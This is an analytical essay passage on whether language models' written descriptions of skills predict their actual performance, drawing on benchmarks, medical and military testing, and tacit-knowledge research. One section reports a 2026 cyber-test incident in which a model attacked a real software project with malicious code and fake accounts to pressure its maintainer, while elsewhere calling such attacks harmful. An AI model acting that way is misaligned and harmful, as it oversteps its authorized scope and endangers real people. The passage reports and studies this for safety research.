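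How-to instructions are a borderline case. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 500 on each of 14 topics as a benchmark of 7,000 items, How2Bench. The model under test receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps in one sentence each. A second language model then compares these with the steps from the web page and looks for a *critical failure*, a fault serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. For example, one model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but left out the 30 days the co-owners have to decide whether to buy it. Another gave a recipe for glazed nuts without the cooking times. The score is the proportion of procedures with no critical failure.

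Nobody carries out the steps that models write for How2Bench. Chang and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* procedures, which a model only has to write, from *executable* ones, which someone can check by running them, and they note that a model can't replace a kitchen tap. How2Bench therefore consists of description items if it is used to test plumbing, but of text-performance items if it is used to test writing instructions, since that skill consists in producing text. Ryle pointed out that giving good advice is a skill of its own, and people often ask chatbots for this kind of help.

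Even as a test of writing instructions, the benchmark is indirect, because a direct test would check whether readers succeed. The grading model agreed with the majority of three human graders in 80.5% of 200 cases, slightly less often than the human graders agreed with one another. It also seems to give longer answers higher scores. When the researchers trained models to score higher without controlling length, the answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the originals, and the scores rose sharply. When they controlled length, training still raised scores by 10 to 13 percentage points. Memory of particular web pages explains little of the score. When the researchers put the source pages into a model's training data ten times, it scored 16.5% on those procedures, compared with 14.0% for pages it had not seen at that stage.

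### Construct validity

Whether How2Bench measures plumbing skill or the ability to write instructions is a question about its *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for properties such as personality, which nobody can measure as directly as height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to language models. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (*convergent* validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant* validity). If four mathematics benchmarks rank models in the same order, and a benchmark of legal knowledge ranks them differently, the four probably have something mathematical in common.

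However, tests may agree because they share a format. Suppose that the scores on two written tests depend on a skill θ, on a general facility with written tests *m*, and on chance *e*:

*x₁* = *a*θ + *bm* + *e₁*

*x₂* = *c*θ + *dm* + *e₂*

If θ, *m* and the chance terms are independent and θ, *m*, *x₁* and *x₂* each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two tests is *ac* + *bd*. If *b* and *d* are both 0.8, the tests would correlate at 0.64 even if neither had anything to do with the skill (*a* = *c* = 0). To rule this out, one has to compare the written test with a test in another format.

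Few designers do so. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, which they had selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. These are some of their counts:

| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses exact match for at least some of the grading | 81.3% |
| Uses artificial tasks for at least some of the test | 40.7% |
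| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Contested terms accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. "Knowledge" is an obvious candidate. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining Knowledge* that research on language models uses the term in ways that fit poorly with philosophers' definitions. For tests of know-how, the most serious of these gaps is probably that so few comparisons were made with a more realistic setting.

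The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Two experts often disagreed about how to classify the same paper. When 46 papers went through a second review, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate even though they are reported with decimals.

A benchmark can also be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of whether a model can solve school mathematics problems, but they are less sure that it measures "logical reasoning", because a model needs reading comprehension to do well. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

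### Doctors on paper and in practice

Medical schools need to know whether their graduates can treat patients, and they have compared written and practical tests for decades. *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) distinguished four levels, known as Miller's pyramid: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller thought that no single method could assess all of medical practice and that each level needed its own methods.

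*Miller's pyramid* (2025), teaching material from NUS Medicine, gives a multiple-choice exam in basic science as an example of testing what a student "knows". A student "knows how" if she can use the patient history and test results in a written case to plan the first steps of treatment. She "shows how" by doing this under observation, perhaps with an actor as the patient. "Does", the top level, refers to what she does in her ordinary work, which examiners seldom see. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) describes this level as largely unexplored when Miller was writing.

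Miller uses "knows how" in a different sense from philosophers. Benedictine University's *assessment and feedback for residents and students* uses placing a chest tube as an example at two levels. The student who "knows how" knows what to do in the right clinical situation, and the student who "shows how" demonstrates it. A ski instructor who can't perform the stunts he teaches would pass at the first level and fail at the second.

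Schools usually test "shows how" with an objective structured clinical examination, in which candidates go from station to station and treat actors or mannequins while examiners fill in checklists. In *Assessment of competence in technical clinical skills of general practitioners*, Jansen, Tan and colleagues (1995) gave an eight-station Dutch version to 49 general practitioners and 47 trainees, who also took a written test of true-or-false statements about clinical skills. In the written part on resuscitation, they had to say whether 90 compressions a minute was a suitable rate for an infant. At the resuscitation station, an examiner checked whether their shoulders were above the patient's breastbone and whether they let air escape from the patient's nose.

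The correlation between the two tests was 0.29, or 0.33 for the written questions that matched the stations. A correlation of 1 would mean that each doctor's practical score could be calculated exactly from the written score, and 0 would mean that the written score didn't help predict it. So 0.33 is low, but neither test was very consistent, which limits how highly they could correlate.

Psychologists correct for this with the *reliability* of each test, which is the share of the variation in scores that is due to real differences between people rather than chance. The formula is:

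corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 and their scores correlate at 0.50, the estimated correlation if both tests were perfectly reliable is 0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.72. This estimate assumes that the chance errors in the two tests are unrelated.

For the Dutch doctors, the practical test had a reliability of only 0.43. The written test had a reliability of 0.68, and its questions matched to the practical test had 0.43. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the practical test and the whole written test from 0.29 to 0.54, and the correlation between the practical test and the matched questions from 0.33 to 0.77. The 0.77 is high, but it depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the practical test and the matched questions had each had a reliability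 of 0.53 instead of 0.43, the corrected correlation would have been 0.62.

Cees van der Vleuten, one of the researchers, had earlier found a correlation of 0.89 between senior medical students' scores on a written and a practical test that followed the same plan. These high figures support the use of written tests for research, but a school deciding whether one student is competent has no perfectly reliable test to use. In *Correlation of a written test of skills and a performance based test*, Remmen (2001) compared 132 true-or-false questions with a 12-station practical exam and also concluded that the written test was good enough for comparing medical schools but could not replace the practical exam for individual students.

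Written scores correlate less strongly with practical scores for single skills. Jansen, Scherpbier and colleagues (1996), in *Performance-based assessment in continuing medical education for general practitioners*, gave 71 doctors a one-day practical course in four skills: examining the shoulder, injecting the shoulder, performing resuscitation, and inserting a tube into a vein. They randomly split the doctors in half, and each half took the practical test after training in two of the skills but before training in the other two. Correlations between written and practical scores on the same skill ranged from −0.20 to 0.43.

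Inserting the tube gave the clearest contrast. Doctors who had not yet been trained to do it scored 50% on the practical checklist, while trained doctors scored 78%. Written scores rose only from 76% before the course to 79% after it. The researchers wrote only six questions on this skill because they struggled to think of others that were meaningful, and they thought the six were probably too easy. They may be right, but we would also expect the questions to be few and easy if much of the skill is hard to put into words.

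A larger body of evidence also shows that scores on written and practical clinical exams tend to be weakly correlated. *Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* (Chang, Holbrook and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found that 31 of 40 correlations between total scores were below 0.40. *Preparedness and performance in pediatric assessment* studied 837 French students and found correlations of 0.29 for one year's class and 0.21 for the next. Of the students in roughly the top third of the written exam, 45.3% were also in the top third of the practical exam, compared with about 34% expected by chance.

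Low reliability probably explains part of this, but the practical exams may also be flawed. The review by Chang, Holbrook and colleagues describes a study in which members of the public watched medical students talk to patients. At three of five stations, their opinions of how well the students communicated were almost unrelated to the examiners' checklist scores. In Canada, low scores on the written part of the national licensing exam predicted poor care years later, and adding the practical part didn't significantly improve the prediction. So we can't assume that the practical exam measures the skill perfectly and that every disagreement is due to flaws in the written one.

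Over several years, written and practical exams seem to measure much the same thing. *The Academic Backbone* analyses marks from five years of written and five years of practical exams at a British medical school. A single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in the ten marks. A possible second factor separated the first two years from the later ones, not written exams from practical ones. Students who did well in the written exams over five years generally did well in the practical ones too, even though a written test of one skill was a poor guide to that skill.

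### Soldiers, mechanics and radio operators

The US armed services carried out the largest comparison outside medicine. They select recruits with ten written tests. For years, they had checked these tests against training grades, which also came mostly from written tests. Skill at taking written tests would raise both scores and make the selection tests look better than they were. In the 1980s, the services started the Job Performance Measurement project, in which testers scored soldiers as they carried out real parts of their jobs. Alexandra Wigdor and Bert Green edited the main report, the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991).

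It gives these correlations between written tests of job knowledge and hands-on performance:

| Service | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Army | mechanic .35, military police .37, cannon crewman .41, motor transport operator .43, infantryman .44, medical specialist .46, tank crewman .47, radio teletype operator .56, administrative specialist .57 |
| Marine Corps | infantry assaultman .49, rifleman .52, mortarman .55, machinegunner .61 |
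| Navy | machinist's mate .39 (generator room) and .43 (engine room), radioman .54 |

These figures are higher than most of the medical ones. Written tests also did better than supervisors, whose ratings of the Army soldiers correlated with hands-on performance at only .18 to .28. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for engine-room mates from .43 to .55, and the National Research Council expected similar increases for the other jobs. Even with those increases, the correlations were far enough below 1 that the Council concluded the two kinds of test were not interchangeable.

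The psychologist John Hunter had argued for much higher correlations, up to .80, assuming that knowing how to do something and being able to do it are much the same. He also had to correct for *range restriction* to reach that figure. Researchers can test only people who passed the selection tests and stayed in the job. These people differ less from one another than applicants do, which usually lowers the correlation. The National Research Council warned that such large corrections rest on strong assumptions.

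Clerks and radio operators, who work largely with words and symbols, are near the top of the range, and mechanics are near the bottom. But machinegunners have the highest figure, so the verbal content of a job can't fully explain the differences. The individual tasks of marine riflemen show a clearer pattern. A written measure of general aptitude correlated at .51 with finding one's way across country but at .13 with firing a rifle, so Ryle's soldier at the shooting range is a good example of someone whose skill is hard to test on paper. The shooting test was less reliable, but correcting for that raises the correlations to about .60 and .19, which widens the gap.

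The Air Force also tried interviews, in which a worker explained how he would do a task, sometimes with the equipment in front of him. Interview scores correlated with hands-on performance at .54 for jet engine mechanics, .57 for avionics communications specialists and .81 for air traffic controllers. The controllers' figure may be high because much of their job consists of saying the right thing. The mechanics' interview consisted of describing tasks, and the National Research Council noted that a person might describe a task well without being able to perform it.

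### From people to models

Written tests thus predict skill in people moderately well, at least over a broad field. They may not predict it as well in language models, because the correlation depends on how the people in the sample learned what they know. The soldiers had all trained for their jobs and worked in them. The Dutch doctors had years of medical school and practice. When they took the one-day practical course, their written scores also rose for three of the four skills, because their teachers talked while the doctors practised. Exams for people rely on the fact that people usually get the words and the skill from the same experience, so someone who has many of the words has probably had much of the practice.

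Nobody in these studies had read every manual on inserting a tube into a vein without ever touching a patient, but a language model can be in roughly that position. It can learn what doctors write about the procedure from text alone, so a perfect score on the six Dutch questions would not be evidence that it had practised. We can't use the correlation among doctors to predict how such a model would perform if it controlled robotic hands, just as we can't use the correlation between height and weight among adults to predict the weight of a tall statue.

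The difference is smaller for skills whose product is text. A model can practise programming by writing programs and running them, and its training data contain other people's programs as well as books about programming. Even for these skills, researchers would have to give a range of models both description items and performance tasks to find out how closely the two sets of scores correlate.

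## Can a model describe a skill that it cannot exercise?

Some researchers have tested whether the same model can both describe a skill and exercise it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use it. It then correctly identified those words as not rhyming. Psychologists use the term *dissociation* for a case in which one ability is present and a related one is absent, and they take it as a sign that the two abilities are separate. Ryle's bad chess player, who can recite every maxim and still plays stupidly, is an imaginary dissociation between describing a skill and exercising it.

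### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues began by asking why exams work on people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so an examiner can detect the misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions a *keystone* set, meaning a minimal set that no human who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.

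They also define this formally. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each of them a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *Fₕ* be all the interpretations that humans might have. Then a minimal set *S* of these texts is a keystone set if, for every *f* in *Fₕ*:

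if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

Let *Fₘ* be the interpretations that models might have. A keystone set for humans is also a valid test for models if *Fₘ* = *Fₕ*, though it is enough that models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that humans can. Otherwise, a model might answer the whole keystone set correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no human would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

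They used a definition as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku clearly has understood what a haiku is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from three domains: literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept in three ways:

- Classifying: the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
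- Generating: it produced an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. These are their failure rates on concepts they had defined correctly:

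| Task | Rate as reported | Share of answers that were wrong | Lowest and highest share for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1 23.5%, Qwen2-VL 33% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 23%, Qwen2-VL 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 29%, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 52% |

The first two columns differ for classifying because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be wrong half the time, so doubling makes a score of 1 equal to chance. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples, not 55%.

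This scaling doubled only the classification rate. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mistakenly halves all three rates to undo the scaling, which it says inflates the results. Its figure of 20% for generating and editing is therefore too low.

The essay makes a better objection to the keystones themselves. Students often pass exams by memorising definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a human has understood. Before their training, the Dutch doctors likewise did much better on the written questions about inserting a tube than on the practical checklist. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but its later answers were only modestly more reliable.

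"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" doesn't measure how often people fail these tasks after giving a correct definition. It gives examples of mistakes that it says nobody who understood the concept would make. A guess in the LessWrong essay puts the human failure rate below 20 to 30%, which is plausible for rhyme schemes. That guess is less obviously right for psychological biases, where the examples to classify were 40 posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the posts, but it is often debatable whether an account of a family quarrel shows a particular bias, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

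Two further tests needed no human labels. In the first, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in 1.5%. In the second test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. On average, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a failure to understand the concept, but many people who understand how cousins are related also lose count of the generations.

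The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested some newer models on the decision procedures of famous investors. Warren Buffett's first step is to ask whether he understands the company's business. He has said he doesn't understand pharmaceuticals, so anyone applying his procedure should reject a drug company at once. A model that goes on to discuss the company's share price has failed, even if the discussion is well written.

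On questions about reconstructing such procedures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an overall score of 0.93 out of 1. When Chen and Qu checked the individual steps, the best models scored only about 0.77, and between 0.57 and 0.62 when they had to apply a procedure to a new case. The overall score gave credit for fluent prose and didn't reflect most of the problem. Chen and Qu call these results preliminary, and they haven't yet measured how well human experts do.

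### Working out the right button and pressing another

Mancoridis and colleagues asked for the definition and its use in separate queries, so a model might have lost track of the definition by the time it needed it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a gap within a single response. They used a *bandit task*, in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are coloured buttons. Each press pays a random amount around that button's fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It should mostly press the buttons that have paid well, but also try the others in case one is better.

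A standard method, the *upper confidence bound* or UCB, gives each button a score and picks the highest. The score is the button's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the button is pressed. In a simple version that Schmied and colleagues used to produce training examples, the bonus after *n* presses is √(1/*n*). If the green button has paid 0.54 on average over four presses and the red one 1.13 over three, green scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04 and red scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, so the method picks red. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before repeating any.

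Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its calculation was the one that really had the highest score. This was so in 89% of cases according to their appendix, or 87% according to their main text. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it made the *greedy* choice, which is the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

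When the best button is one the model has already tried, it is also the greedy choice, and Schmied and colleagues count pressing it as best rather than greedy. The presses they counted as greedy therefore all came while some button was still untried. In those cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one. In a separate experiment, they had the model try every button once at the start, and it then did almost as well as the UCB method. The model seems to have been fairly good at choosing among known buttons but bad at exploring, which is a narrower fault than a general inability to act on its reasoning.

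Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and makes it more likely to repeat what led to them. The rewards were the payoffs of the buttons. Both versions earned more after training, and the smallest one tried more of the buttons, an increase of 12% when there were ten. It explored even more when they added a reward for each new button. Schmied and colleagues say that the training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they had measured that gap in the 27B model, which they didn't train this way, so they showed that the smaller models played better without directly showing that the gap had narrowed.

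They also trained the smallest model to imitate games played by the UCB method. The model learned to play about as well as UCB, even when the examples contained only the button presses and none of the calculations.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, found a similar gap in a different game. In each round, one of two options earns a point, and a source tells the model which one. Partway through, the source may start reporting the opposite. The model also sees an independent record of one round, which is enough to settle whether the source is lying. Nik Khah asked the model in one prompt whether the source was honest and in another which of two new options earned the point. If the source is lying, the right answer to the second question is the option it reported as losing.

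Nik Khah looked at the games in which a model had correctly called the source a liar. In these, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right option 14.5% of the time, or 18% if the payoffs had also changed. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the model usually chose as if the source were honest, even though it had called the source a liar when asked. Llama 3.1 70B did better, at 37% and 44%, but still worse than guessing.

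These models are from 2024, and Nik Khah made them answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Both prompts included the rule that a source might start reporting the opposite of each result, but the second question didn't mention honesty. A model therefore had to decide whether the source was lying and, if so, reverse its report in a single step. Many people would also believe the report if they had to answer immediately. The result is good evidence about these models' first responses, but weak evidence about what they could do with time to reason.

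### Decisions that one sentence changed

Newer models have similar trouble with harder decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, on 20 decisions from real biology laboratories. The agents received the records the scientists had at the time and had to say what to do next. Reilly and colleagues, who work for the company Gamow Labs, graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

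The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The five agents together met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing to or ranking something. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra a second try at five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each. The added sentence pointed to evidence that the agent already had but didn't state the answer. GPT-6 Astra got all five right.

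One of the five tasks was about compounds that kill cells. One compound had activated a signalling pathway much more strongly than three others, but nobody had tested whether the signalling killed the cells. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. The added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." In another task, the agents had to choose between two ways of cutting up DNA. They all looked at the most common fragment size and ignored a large amount of uncut DNA elsewhere on the graph. The hint for GPT-6 Astra was to judge each graph by the whole range of sizes.

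Reilly and colleagues ran each task once with the hint and don't report repeating the five tasks without it. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so some decisions might have changed anyway. Luck is unlikely to explain all five, though. Even with a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, GPT-6 Astra would have got all five right only about 3% of the time. The lack of a comparison with a useless hint, such as an instruction to think carefully about the evidence, is a better reason for caution. The improvement was also uneven, with the total score rising from 20% to 75% on the task about cell death but only from 35% to 40% on the DNA task.

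Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in the result. It offers to produce more tasks like these for partners, and the offer is more attractive if models have the relevant knowledge and need only better training to use it. A laboratory's actual decision may not have been the best one. LabBench also tests only the choice of experiments, and hands-on trials are needed to find out whether a model can help somebody carry them out.

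Reilly and colleagues conclude that "the knowledge is latent", since the hints contain no biology. That seems right for biological knowledge. But when an agent has already designed the experiment that would find a cause, telling it to look for one comes close to telling it which experiment to choose. Experienced biologists are valuable partly because they notice the need to look for a cause without a hint.

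### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model can also take actions that it says are harmful. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

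The worst of these was an attack on a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They observed what the model did and also asked it directly about the limits of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were only part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

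Mythos 5 obviously had the skill to attack, and its answers suggest that it could also recognise a harmful attack. It may have assumed a simulation when it acted and a real target when it answered questions. Or its training may have made it pursue the task so strongly that it accepted any excuse to continue. Its poor reasons fit the second explanation slightly better, but models also reason badly when doing so serves no goal. Either way, its answers to a written test on whether such attacks were harmful would have been a misleading guide to its actions.

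### Why descriptions and performances differ

A model that describes a task correctly and then fails at it may lack the know-how. Singh (2026) gives a fairly clear example in *Scaffolding the Strategist*. Singh gave two OpenAI models problems about competing firms, some of which required them to work out hidden facts, such as a rival café's costs, from prices and sales. A grader recorded whether each answer to these problems identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini usually identified the right principle in 20 to 30% of its answers, but it applied one correctly in only one answer out of 135, probably because it couldn't do the calculations. None of Singh's four ways of restructuring the prompt made much difference.

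In other cases, the failure may come from the *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Singh's other model, GPT-5-mini, reasons before it answers. With an ordinary prompt, it identified the right principle in 10 of 27 answers and carried one out in 5. When Singh told it to state its principles, make predictions and only then decide, both figures were 7. Singh concludes that this prompt "fully closes" the gap.

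That is too generous, because the number of correct executions rose by two while the number of correct principles fell by three. Singh's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or four of the 27 answers, apparently because it counts answers that named the right principle but failed to carry it out. If so, another four answers got the execution right without naming the right principle, and the two groups cancel out in the totals. With only 27 answers, none of these changes is large enough to support a strong conclusion.

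LabBench is the best evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Ryle's chess player might not think of the right maxim, or might not see how it applied. In the five hinted tasks, GPT-6 Astra had only the first problem, because it applied the maxim as soon as somebody supplied it. An intellectualist could say that it knew how to choose the experiment all along and failed to use its knowledge. Ryle would have answered that thinking of the right maxim at the right time is a large part of knowing how. In practice, it matters who supplies the hint. A biologist who plans her own experiments may find GPT-6 Astra an excellent assistant, but it isn't yet reliable enough to plan them for her.

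The bandit result is harder to explain in any of these ways, because Gemma2 could do the calculation and had the result available. Training improved the play of smaller models in the same family, which suggests that they had lacked a habit of acting on such results. This fits well with Ryle's idea of a skill as a disposition.

People also fail to act on what they know, and for much the same reasons. A driver who knows that she should check her blind spot sometimes forgets. A smoker knows that cigarettes are bad for him but wants one anyway. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people who do what they know to be wrong are like drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles. He adds that students new to a subject can string its sentences together without yet knowing it. So Mancoridis and colleagues go too far when they write that their models' combinations of right and wrong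 answers are irreconcilable with any that a human would give.

But the human cases usually have an obvious cause. The smoker has a craving, and the doctors who did badly on the practical test hadn't yet had the training. It would be strange for a person to keep writing that he should press the blue button and then pressing the red one if he had no reason to prefer red. Examiners can normally assume that a person who has just worked out the right choice will make it, but the bandit study is a good reason not to assume this about a model.

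Describing a task can also make people worse at it. In experiments published in 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards. Singh sees a parallel in GPT-5-mini, whose average score fell by 0.63 points out of 10 when it had to state and commit to a method before solving the problem. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21. The parallel is loose, but testers who ask for the description first may cause some of the failures they count.

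## Can a model exercise a skill that it cannot describe?

People often have skills that they can't describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, was that we can recognise a face among a million others but usually can't say how. Philosophers and psychologists call knowledge *tacit* if it guides what people do but they haven't put it into words, or can't. Polanyi's sentence could refer to either kind. A test that asks for descriptions misses both kinds, but a better question might bring out knowledge that people just haven't put into words.

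### Skills that people can't report

The best-known evidence comes from amnesia. Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember doing the task before.

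In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found the same with a less physical skill, reading mirror-reversed words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes their experiment, in which eight amnesic patients and six other people read aloud from cards with three nouns each on three consecutive days and again after 13 weeks. Everyone became faster, even on words that appeared only once, so they had learned to read mirrored text and hadn't just memorised the cards. The patients learned this as quickly as the others and still had the skill after the 13 weeks.

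Many psychologists concluded that the brain stores skills and facts in separate systems, which would be awkward for intellectualists. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, replied that HM needed to know some facts about the task before he could start, and that he got them from spoken instructions each time. That is true, but he heard much the same instructions on the first day and the third, so they can't explain why he got better.

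These cases don't quite show a skill that nobody could describe. The patients forgot that they had practised, but HM might have been able to say what his hand was doing while he traced the star. Berry and Broadbent (1984) came closer to the question in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. They asked people with normal memories to control simple computer simulations, then gave them written questions about how the simulations worked.

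One simulation was a sugar factory. The player chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep output at a target of 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it. If *W* is the number of workers in hundreds and *P* is output in thousands of tons, then

*Pₜ* = 2*Wₜ* − *Pₜ₋₁*

with both numbers kept between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of the turns, the program also moved the output up or down by one unit at random. The rule is short but hard to guess. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the player employs 900 workers. Leaving the random changes aside, output jumps to 12,000. If she keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000 and then returns to 12,000, so a cautious player who changes nothing sees output swing wildly.

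Practice made Berry and Broadbent's players better at control but no better at answering questions. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing. Players who were better at control were worse at answering questions, and some psychologists took this as a sign that people have two ways of learning that interfere with each other.

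Buchner and colleagues found a simpler explanation for that last result. A good player keeps the factory's output near the target and so sees little of how the factory behaves elsewhere, while a bad player sees output vary widely and learns what happens in many more situations. The questions covered the whole range, so some were about situations that good players had never encountered. In an experiment with 38 students in Bonn, the better players had encountered fewer different situations, and students who had encountered more of them answered more questions correctly.

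This doesn't explain why instruction failed to improve control. But Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed later studies of the sugar factory task and concluded that people can report more of what they learn than the early results suggested. The gap between how well people control the factory and how well they answer questions about it seems to depend a good deal on which questions the experimenter asks.

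### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be written down, but people may be keeping it secret or may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. Collins had seen this in the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone. The length of a certain wire mattered, and some laboratories got it right by copying a working laser without knowing why it worked.

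*Somatic* tacit knowledge concerns what our bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out a formula for staying upright that uses a cyclist's speed and angle of tilt to determine the curve she should steer. No human can ride by calculating this curve, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Language is the standard example. Collins also mentions a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but it could not judge whether a loaf is good enough for the people who will eat it.

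In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit. He thinks they can't do this with collective tacit knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow. He also doesn't credit machines with any knowledge, because they don't share our social life.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins is classifying tasks rather than anyone's knowledge of them. Engineers who build a robot that rides a bicycle by formula have learned something about cycling, but a girl who already rides still does so as she did before and can't say how. This objection seems right, and it separates the question of whether anyone could write a skill down from the question of whether the person or model being tested can, which are easy to confuse in testing. A test item that asks for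 a description of the skill addresses only the second question.

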